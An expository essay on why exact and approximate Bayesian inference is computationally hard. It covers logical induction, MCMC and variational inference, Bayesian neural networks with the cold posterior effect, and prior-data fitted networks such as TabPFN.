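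Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, shows how to turn a logical formula, such as "neither x1 nor x2, and not x3", into a Bayesian network. Each variable becomes a statement with no parents and a probability of 1/2. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a statement whose parents are the parts it applies to, and whose probability table contains only 0s and 1s. The last statement stands for the whole formula, and its probability is s/2^n if s of the 2^n possible assignments make the formula true. In the example, only one of the eight assignments does (all three variables false), so the probability is 1/8. A formula is satisfiable exactly when this probability is above 0, so an efficient method for exact inference would also solve satisfiability efficiently.

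Cooper's result concerns the worst case, so it rules out only methods that must give exact answers in every network. It also leaves open whether NP-hard problems are intractable. This is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026. Complexity theorists generally believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, as Huggins notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013).

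Exact inference is probably even harder than satisfiability, because s/2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments, not just whether one exists. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. A formula without "not", such as "(A or B) and (B or C)", is always true when all its variables are true. Counting its satisfying assignments requires going through cases. There are four with B true and one with B false, so five of the eight assignments satisfy it. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable in general for formulas like this, even when the clauses are short and each variable appears only a few times. Approximating the count is also intractable for most of the restricted forms Roth studied.

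### Why approximation is no general cure

An approximation can have a small absolute error but a large relative error. If the true probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.01, the absolute error is only 0.009, but the estimate is ten times the true value.

In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 0.5 when estimating conditional probabilities in every Bayesian network. Always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. According to Kwisthout, their proof holds even with only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

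This is because an efficient algorithm that always came within 0.49 of the real probability could also find a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula. We would build the formula's network and ask for the probability that x1 is true given that the formula is true. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment has x1 true. If the answer is below 0.5, the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment has x1 false. We would fix x1 at that value, ask the same question about x2, and so on, until after n questions we had a satisfying assignment. If the formula had none, the assignment we ended up with would fail when checked against the formula. Huggins adds that randomized algorithms, which need only succeed with high probability, face a similar barrier.

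The difficulty with absolute error comes from the evidence. Without evidence, a computer can simulate the network many times and count how often a statement is true. With evidence, it has to discard every run that contradicts that evidence. This works well enough in the screening network, where about 6% of simulated women have two positive tests. But if the evidence is that a formula with 300 variables is true, and only one assignment satisfies it, each run has a 1 in 2^300 chance of being kept.

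Some Bayesian problems are NP-hard even to approximate. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, explains that it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of some observations, or one that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. These results challenge a frequent reply from cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian, that the mind only approximates the exact calculation.

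Yet approximate algorithms often run quickly and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms do well on inputs that happen to be tractable, with no guarantee on others. They recommend stating which restrictions make a problem easy, then checking whether the problems people face meet them. The same approach seems right for AI systems, because good results on a set of test problems show little about problems with a different structure.

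One useful restriction is low treewidth, which roughly means that the network's connections are close to a simple branching tree. If each day's weather depends only on the day before, a computer can work out each day's probabilities from the previous day's, without listing every possible week. For yes-or-no statements, the number of steps is about n × 2^(w+1), where n is the number of statements and w is the treewidth. With 300 statements, that is about 1,200 steps for a treewidth of 1, 600,000 for 10, and 7 × 10^17 for 50. Kwisthout describes low treewidth as necessary for efficient exact inference, and sufficient when each variable has few possible values.

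Avoiding extreme probabilities also helps. The translation of formulas into networks relied on tables of 0s and 1s. Dagum and Luby (1997) explain in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that their hardness result is for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They measured extremeness by the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities a statement can have as its parents vary. In the screening network, the chance of a positive test varies from 2% to 90%, a ratio of 45. For an "and" the ratio is infinite. If the largest ratio in a network is modest, their randomised algorithm efficiently estimates conditional probabilities with a small relative error. Kwisthout points out that the number of observed statements must be small too. Many weak pieces of evidence can together rule things out almost as sharply as a 0 would.

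### Solomonoff's universal prior

Even when a network is easy to compute with, someone must choose its statements and supply its probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would remove most of this choice by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces a sequence of observations.

The universal prior of a sequence is the probability that a computer's output begins with that sequence when its program is chosen by random coin tosses. Each program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L, the probability that the tosses produce it, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one-millionth. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a fairly high prior because a short program can print them, while a million typical coin tosses have a tiny one because no program much shorter than the sequence can. To predict the next bit, we discard the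 programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, then compare the total weight of those that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes Solomonoff's predictor as predicting at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. With the logarithmic penalty, measured in bits, the constant is roughly the length of the rival predictor's program. If a 10,000-bit program captures the regularities in some data, Solomonoff's predictor, with no prior knowledge of the subject, will do worse than that program by at most about 10,000 bits in total, even over trillions of predictions. The constant also depends on the choice of computer, which could make it large.

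No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. If one could, we could write a program that calculates the prediction for each next bit and prints whichever bit has the lower probability. The output would be a computable sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor would eventually have to predict it almost perfectly. But it would give every bit that appears a probability of at most a half, which is a contradiction. For any computable predictor, the same construction produces a computable sequence that it predicts no better than chance. A computer can approach the universal prior by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't in general determine how close it has come, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the next bit later.

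### Credence 1 in every theorem

The axioms also constrain a reasoner who has nothing left to observe. Normalization requires a credence of 1 in whatever is true in every possibility, including every theorem of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the credence must be 0. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10% would be a sensible credence, but the axioms rule it out in both cases.

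This demand is known as logical omniscience. More computing time would settle the digit of π, but no amount of it would meet the demand in full. Work in logic in the 1930s implies that no program can assign probability 1 to every provable statement of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one, however long it spends on each. The betting argument has the same problem, because a bookie can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't.

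The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Hacking proposed another in 1967. Under such proposals, if A implies B but a person has not yet proved it, they may be more confident of A than of B. This removes an impossible demand, but as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it does not specify what the credences should be before the proof.

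### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, offered an answer to that question. They treat credences as prices in a market and weaken the Dutch book condition, so that only some bookies count. The set-up has four parts:

1. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
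2. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement. Like the tickets in the Dutch book argument, a share is worth $1 if the statement is true.
3. Traders are programs that see the past and present prices and place orders to buy or sell at those prices. Each trader must work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. The test values its shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far.

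The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys a share every day risks a limited sum until the proof appears and then makes 50 cents a day, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor can still make mistakes that give traders only a limited profit, so it doesn't need to know every theorem in advance.

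Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then proves "A or B", the shares must together be worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only when a proof appears, where prices would just be forecasts of provability. In such a market, if neither a statement nor its negation were provable, shares in both would be worthless, and their prices could not sensibly sum to $1.

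The algorithm finds prices that pass by combining the traders into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and looking for prices at which the supertrader has almost nothing to gain by trading. Such prices might not exist if a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, if a statement is true only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

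They prove that this algorithm satisfies the criterion, and that much else follows:

- Every price settles down in the limit. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable statement. Statements that are neither get something in between.
- Prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, though no proof covers all inputs at once. The statement that it does so for input n will have a price close to $1 by day n, once n is large enough, even if running the program would take far longer.
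- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

These results show that uncertainty about logic can have a coherent theory, but the guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take. On any given day, the prices may be badly incoherent. Finding prices is also far too slow to be practical, because the algorithm in effect tries lists of prices until one works. Even if prices are limited to whole cents, there are about 10^40 possible lists for 20 statements. The algorithm also can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

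### What "close" can mean

If a machine can only approximate Bayesian reasoning, it matters what the approximation preserves. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, considers three readings of the claim that a mind approximates Bayesian inference by doing some other computation, and finds problems with each. When researchers can calculate the exact posterior, KL divergence gives a clear measure of the error. When they can't, they can still ask how far a set of credences is from being coherent.

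The usual theory classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent, without distinguishing slight incoherence from severe incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) examines how to measure the degree of incoherence. One natural measure is the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is 0.02 in the earlier example of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. This is also the largest improvement in the Brier score that the person could be certain of. Another measure is the sure loss that a bookie can impose, which is $0.20 in the same example.

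Squared distance from coherence and guaranteed betting loss can rank people differently. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.55 in each of ten unrelated statements and 0.55 in each of their negations. Ben has 0.7 in one statement and 0.7 in its negation, but is coherent about the other nine. Ann's squared distance is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.08, so Ben is more incoherent by that measure. But if a bookie sells them tickets that pay $1 if true on every statement and negation, at prices equal to their credences, Ann is certain to lose $1.00 and Ben $0.40. Whether many small faults are worse than one large fault depends on what the measure is for.

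Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that becoming more coherent benefits even someone who never becomes fully coherent. They proved that, under suitable proper scores, moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy at every step, whatever the truth. For example, lowering credences in a claim and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.55 each reduces the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505, whether the claim is true or false, and halves the sure loss to $0.10. Konek thinks, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, that Staffel's version of the argument needs a small change to explain why less incoherent credences are better.

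The guarantee covers only that straight path. Someone with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A could become fully coherent by switching to 0.1 and 0.9, but if A is true, their Brier score would worsen from 0.10 to 1.62. One person's credences can therefore be less incoherent than another's without being more accurate.

Babic raises a different objection in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*. Two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias toss it once and update on the result. If it lands heads, the person who started out more coherent remains so, but if it lands tails, the other person becomes more coherent. Babic finds it odd that a coin toss should decide who is more rational when both updated diligently. The objection depends on how incoherent people should update, which Babic admits is unclear. In this example, both multiply their priors by the likelihoods without rescaling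 the total to 1, to preserve their original incoherence. Rescaling would make both of them coherent and remove the reversal, but it would also hide the incoherence that the measure was meant to record.

Finding the nearest coherent credences is harder. Even checking whether credences are coherent is NP-hard in general, because a credence of 1 in a long formula is coherent only if the formula is satisfiable. In practice, researchers measure incoherence over small groups of statements whose logical relations they already know, such as an event and its negation.

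## Algorithms that approximate a posterior

Given a prior and a likelihood, a program can quickly multiply the two for any single hypothesis. The slow part of applying Bayes' rule is computing P(E), the sum of those products over every hypothesis. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum by drawing samples from the posterior, while variational inference searches for a simpler distribution that resembles the posterior. The proofs that approximation is hard in general apply to both methods, but both work well on many of the models people use.

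Programmers now often write such models in a probabilistic programming language. They write code that uses random choices to simulate how the data could have arisen, then enter the data they have. General-purpose algorithms do the inference. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, dates the modern tools to about 2015 and expects AI coding assistants to cut the time needed to program some models from weeks to a day or less.

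### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm, which dates from 1953. Take the woman with two positive tests, and the network in which a harmless cyst can cause false alarms. She may or may not have cancer, and may or may not have a cyst, which makes four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Cyst only | 0.05132 | 85.9% |
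| Cancer only | 0.00729 | 12.2% |
| Cancer and cyst | 0.00081 | 1.4% |
| Neither | 0.00036 | 0.6% |

With only four hypotheses, we can get the last column by dividing each product by their sum. The Metropolis algorithm never needs the sum:

1. Start at any hypothesis, such as "cyst only".
2. Pick cancer or cyst at random and propose switching it on or off.
3. Divide the product for the proposed hypothesis by the product for the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
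4. Record the current hypothesis, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

When the current hypothesis is "cyst only", the proposal to switch cancer on has a ratio of 0.00081 / 0.05132, or about 1/63, so the program accepts it about once in 63 tries. It always accepts the reverse move. The program estimates the posterior probability of each hypothesis as that hypothesis's share of the records.

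The rule works because it balances the moves between any two hypotheses. If the program spends 63 times as long at "cyst only" as at "cancer and cyst", but accepts a proposed move out only 1/63 as often as a proposed move back, it makes equal numbers of moves in each direction, and the share of time it spends at each hypothesis stays the same. As long as the program can get from every hypothesis to every other, these shares converge on the exact posterior, though there is no guarantee of how soon.

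The program is slow even on this tiny example. It stays at "cyst only" for 88 steps on average, and after leaving, it returns on its next move half the time. A run of 50 steps that starts at "cyst only" has a 56% chance of never leaving, in which case it puts the probability of cancer at 0%. Statisticians say such a chain mixes poorly. Because the program changes one switch at a time, it has to pass through an implausible explanation to get from one plausible explanation, a cyst, to the other, cancer. Letting it change both switches at once would help, because the direct move from "cyst only" to "cancer only" has a ratio of 0.14. In a large problem, though, nobody knows in advance which explanations are plausible.

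The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points. The R-hat statistic then compares the variation across all the chains combined to the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means that a single chain varies about as much as all of them combined, while a large value means that the chains are stuck in different regions. The check can miss a problem if every chain starts at "cyst only". *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is always possible that every chain has missed a region that holds most of the probability.

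### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The programmer chooses a family of simple distributions, and the program searches for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior. In the common "mean-field" version, all the unknowns are independent under q. For the woman with two positive tests, q then has only two parameters, a probability of cancer and a probability of a cyst.

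The program can't measure the distance from q to the posterior directly, because it doesn't know the posterior. It instead maximises a quantity that it can calculate, the evidence lower bound:

bound = average log-likelihood under q − KL divergence of q from the prior

The first term is higher when q puts more probability on hypotheses that explain the data, and the second lowers the bound as q moves away from the prior. The bound equals log P(E) minus the KL divergence of q from the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the bound can't exceed log P(E). Since log P(E) is the same for every q, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior.

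In the example, log P(E) is −2.82. The best mean-field q reaches −2.95 with a 99.2% chance of a cyst and a 1.6% chance of cancer, far below the exact posterior of 13.6% for cancer. A mean-field q with the right separate probabilities, 13.6% for cancer and 87.2% for a cyst, reaches only −3.26. It treats the two as independent, so it must give 12% to "cancer and cyst" and 11% to "neither", both of which the posterior almost rules out.

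This happens because the KL divergence here averages over q, whereas the measure used to grade the doctor's estimate averages over the exact posterior. The penalty is therefore large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but small when q leaves out a plausible explanation. As a result, variational inference tends to concentrate on one explanation and understate the uncertainty.

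The error can go the other way for predictions, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Suppose a model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of two inputs. In the training data the two inputs are always equal, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Say the exact posterior gives the sum a variance of 0.02 and the difference a variance of 2. The best mean-field approximation gives both a variance of about 0.04. That is far too small for the difference but twice the correct value for the sum, and predictions on inputs like those in training depend only on the sum. Odgers and colleagues showed that, with the usual prior, the approximation always overestimates the predictive variance when averaged over the training inputs.

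### Approximation error and model error

A program can give the woman a wrong probability of cancer for two unrelated reasons. The first is approximation error. With a mean-field approximation, the network with the cyst gives 1.6% instead of 13.6%, and a better algorithm would remove this error. The second is a wrong model. If the program treats the two tests as independent, the exact posterior is 50.3%, so a better algorithm would not correct it. More data may not correct it either. A third positive test raises it to 91.0%, while the network with the cyst gives 16.5%.

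Errors in the model and errors in the approximation can partly cancel, so a crude approximation sometimes predicts better than the exact posterior of the same faulty model. Good predictions alone therefore don't show that an algorithm has approximated the posterior well. One way to separate the errors is to test the algorithm on data simulated from the model. The model is then correct by construction, so any systematic failure must come from the approximation.

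### Posteriors over a network's weights

The same methods apply to a neural network if we treat each possible setting of its weights as a hypothesis. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, credits this approach to David MacKay (1992) and Radford Neal (1995). Ordinary training produces a single setting. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a prior over the weights, usually a bell curve centered on zero for each weight, and conditions on the training data. To classify a new image, it uses the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions from all the settings. If one plausible setting gives "cat" 95% and an equally plausible one gives it 15%, the average is a cautious 55%.

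Modern networks have at least millions of weights, and comparing two settings of those weights exactly requires running the whole training set through the network with each. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons gives 3,628,800 equivalent versions of most solutions. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) found that these peaks are less of an obstacle than they seem. When a network has many more neurons than its task requires, the posterior becomes less fragmented, and the distribution of each weight moves closer to its prior.

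Most practitioners use cheaper substitutes:

- The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinarily trained network and puts a bell curve around its weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the error rises steeply and wide where it hardly changes. A full description of the curve for a million weights would be a table of 10^12 numbers, so programs simplify it.
- Mean-field variational inference learns a separate average and variance for each weight.
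- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, both in training and when making predictions, and averages the predictions from several random selections.
- A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions.

The first two describe the area around one solution. An ensemble covers several solutions but has only one point at each. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout and ensembles as giving up theoretical rigour for ease of use and good results.

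### The cold posterior puzzle

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that a Bayesian average of networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that estimates gradients from small batches of images and skips the accept-or-reject step. Each run made 1,500 passes through the training images and produced 27 networks to average. The average classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network.

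The average did much better when the posterior was sharpened by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/2, two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31, as if every piece of data had been counted twice and the prior squared. Accuracy improved markedly below T = 1/10, and even at T = 1/10,000 the average beat the single network. Bayes' rule doesn't allow the same evidence to be counted thousands of times, so this "cold posterior effect" suggested that something was wrong with the sampler, the prior or the likelihood.

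Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler on data simulated from small networks drawn from the prior. T = 1 worked best on these data, and the results agreed closely with those of a more exact sampler. This is evidence against approximation error as the main cause, though only for networks with ten neurons per layer. They became more suspicious of the prior because a network drawn from it at random typically put nearly all the photographs into the same few categories, which a good classifier would not do. But widening or narrowing the prior did not remove the effect.

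A year later, Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample from the posterior as exactly as they could, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current weights as a particle sliding over the posterior's landscape. Following the slopes lets the method propose distant moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains on 512 of Google's specialised processors and kept 720 samples. The computation was equivalent to over 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with 200 for the ordinary network in Wenzel's experiment.

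| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same top answer as the near-exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

The agreement figures in the last column are for ordinary images. The chains gave similar predictions, with R-hat below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. But R-hat was very large for some individual weights, which shows that the chains had not fully explored the posterior. Ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the near-exact predictions than mean-field variational inference did.

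At T = 1, the near-exact sampler beat every substitute in the table on ordinary images. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. Wenzel's team had used augmentation for the photographs, and when Izmailov's team reran their code without it, the effect disappeared. The altered copies do provide extra evidence about what the pictured objects look like, but the standard likelihood cannot properly account for it. Augmentation is still very useful, since the near-exact sampler's 89.6% without it is below the 92.2% that Wenzel's ordinary network reached with it.

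Augmentation can't fully explain the effect, because Wenzel and colleagues also found it in a film-review task where they didn't use augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best on the same task, but with a much narrower prior. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) had proposed another form of model error. The usual priors imply that labels are noisy, but two people labelling the same CIFAR-10 photograph would nearly always agree. Each label is therefore stronger evidence than the model assumes, and lowering the temperature partly corrects for this.

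When Izmailov's team added noise, blur and other corruptions to the test photographs, the near-exact sampler did slightly worse than a single ordinary network and much worse than an ensemble. One possible reason is that some pixel patterns never occur in clean photographs, so the training data don't constrain the weights that respond to them. Those weights keep their prior distribution, and each sampled network gets random values for them. These values do no harm until noise produces the patterns. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty that shrinks such weights towards zero. If this explanation is right, the prior causes the problem, and a more exact approximation of the posterior would reproduce it more closely.

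The 2026 papers show that approximation error can also produce a cold posterior effect. Odgers and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. In the regression with two weights, the mean-field variance for familiar inputs was twice the correct value, and a temperature of 1/2 halves it. For unfamiliar inputs, where the mean-field variance is too small, a temperature above 1 works better.

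Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods, each with four simple priors, on three image datasets without augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference, though they caution that more carefully designed priors might matter more. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for mean-field methods, varied for the Laplace approximation, and was weaker for ensembles whose members are pushed apart during training. The effect now seems to have several causes. The mean-field explanation doesn't apply to Wenzel's experiments, which used sampling, and augmentation can't explain the effect in Cheng's, which used none.

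### Larger networks

Sampling has come to require much less computation since 2021. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, provided each chain starts from an already trained network and many chains run in parallel. It collects results from several recent papers. For an image network with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ensemble, and gave higher probabilities to the correct labels. Sampling 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a version of the language model Llama 3 made it better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of text (0.95 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance) but slightly worse at predicting English.

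These samplers usually skip the accept-or-reject step, and Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that each chain explores only a local region. They consider the resulting errors small compared with those from a bad starting point or too few samples. They may well be right, but their evidence is mostly about prediction, so it makes a good case for using the samplers without showing as clearly that they have found the posterior.

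Another way to save work is to be uncertain about only a few weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) does this for language models with up to 30 billion weights, by placing a posterior only on the small set of extra weights that adapt a model to a new task. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, an October preprint, instead look for a few directions in which to vary all the weights together. They start from a trained network, find the directions in which its error curves most sharply, and apply the Laplace approximation to those alone. The variance in each direction is

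variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/prior variance)

where λ is the curvature of the average error in that direction and β is the weight given to the data. Bayes' rule makes β proportional to the number of training examples. Edeling and Coveney compared this with a β that ignores the number of examples, as if the whole data set counted as one average example. With noise of 0.1, a curvature of 1 and a prior variance of 1, a thousand examples give a variance of 0.00001 under the standard rule and 0.0099 under theirs.

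Each test added directions until 90% intervals contained at least 90% of the held-out data. On a simulated curve with 50 training points, the proposed rule needed 2 directions and the standard rule needed 31. With 1,000 points, the proposed rule still needed 2, while the standard rule needed 43 and its average prediction no longer followed the curve well. In a test on concrete strength, using a model with about a million weights, the proposed rule needed 3 directions. The standard rule's intervals contained only about 60% of the held-out data even with 50 directions.

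This is roughly the opposite of a cold posterior, since it weakens the evidence instead of strengthening it. It seems to compensate for approximation error, because fixing a million weights in all but three directions discards most of the uncertainty, and exaggerating the uncertainty in those three makes up for the loss. Edeling and Coveney do not consider the standard rule defective, since a posterior is supposed to narrow as data accumulate. But with the evidence weakened, the width of their intervals depends more on the check against held-out data than on Bayes' rule. In the concrete test, the same 103 samples were used to choose the number of directions and to measure the coverage, so the 90% figure needs confirmation on fresh data.

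The method did less well on a network with 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. Without weight uncertainty, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were valid. Edeling and Coveney's rule reduced this to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard rule hardly changed it. Edeling and Coveney had not expected better predictions, because the network was already fairly well calibrated, and they used it to study how sensitive its output is to changes in the weights. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, adds in the article *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

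## Neural networks that learn to predict as a Bayesian would

Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference start a new computation for every data set. A neural network can instead do most of the computation in advance, by training on many simulated problems drawn from a prior, and then answer a new problem in a single pass. The usual training penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. This penalty already favours Bayesian predictions, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network.

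### Why log loss rewards Bayesian predictions

Take coins of unknown bias, where the bias p is the chance of heads, and suppose the prior treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws a bias from the prior and simulates some flips.
2. The network receives the flips, but not the bias, and outputs a probability q that the next flip is heads.
3. The computer simulates the next flip. The penalty is −log q for heads and −log(1 − q) for tails.
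4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

The network's input is the same in every run where it receives heads, heads, tails, heads, so its predicted probability of heads, q, must also be the same, even though the coins have different biases. If a fraction r of these runs continue with heads, the average penalty over them is −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q). Its slope, −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), is zero only at the minimum, where q = r. Any other q raises the average penalty by the KL divergence between the two predictions. The same holds for every other sequence of flips, so the network with the lowest average penalty outputs, for each sequence, the fraction of runs that continue with heads.

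That fraction is the posterior predictive. A coin with bias p produces heads, heads, tails, heads with probability p³(1 − p), which averages 1/20 over the prior. It produces the same flips followed by another head with probability p⁴(1 − p), which averages 1/30. So r = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3. A Bayesian who conditions on the four flips and averages p over the posterior gets the same answer. After h heads in n flips, the formula is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Predicting the raw frequency, 3/4, would raise the expected log loss by 0.017 nats.

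The argument does not depend on coins or on a uniform prior. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that it describes the ideal predictor and leaves open whether a given network can represent or learn that predictor. The penalty is also an average over the training problems, so a bad answer to an input that almost never comes up adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the theorem does not constrain answers to inputs that never come up.

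### Prior-data fitted networks

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into a general method. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on simulated data sets. For each one, the simulator draws a rule from the prior and generates cases that follow it. The network's input is a whole data set, such as 50 patients' measurements and diagnoses, plus the measurements of one more patient whose diagnosis it must predict. After training, a user can supply real data and get a prediction without any change to the network's weights. Müller and colleagues call the trained network a prior-data fitted network.

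The prior can be anything a programmer can simulate. Markov chain Monte Carlo also requires computing the product of prior and likelihood for each hypothesis, which can be hard. Müller's team left out the position signals that encode input order in most transformers, so shuffling the patients does not change the prediction.

The team first tested the network on Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves with a formula for the exact posterior predictive. The network's averages and error bars were nearly identical to the exact ones. No such formula exists when features such as the curve's smoothness are also unknown. The team could still rank methods in that case because, by the log-loss theorem, the method with the lowest average penalty on simulated data is the closest to the exact answer. The network came closer to that answer than two standard approximations. It was more than 200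 times as fast as one and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as the other, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. These times exclude training, so the network saves computing time overall only when many data sets share a prior.

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. As *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains, its training tables are all synthetic. A program creates random systems of cause and effect and generates the tables' columns from them.

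The original TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 was the first such network to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had been the usual choice for decades. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced the latest version in September, which accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, and beats the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons.

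Conventional neural networks tuned to each table still do better on very large tables, and on some tables where the test cases come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the earlier TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on a diabetes data set (0.842 against 0.828, where 1 is perfect), but lower on MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819).

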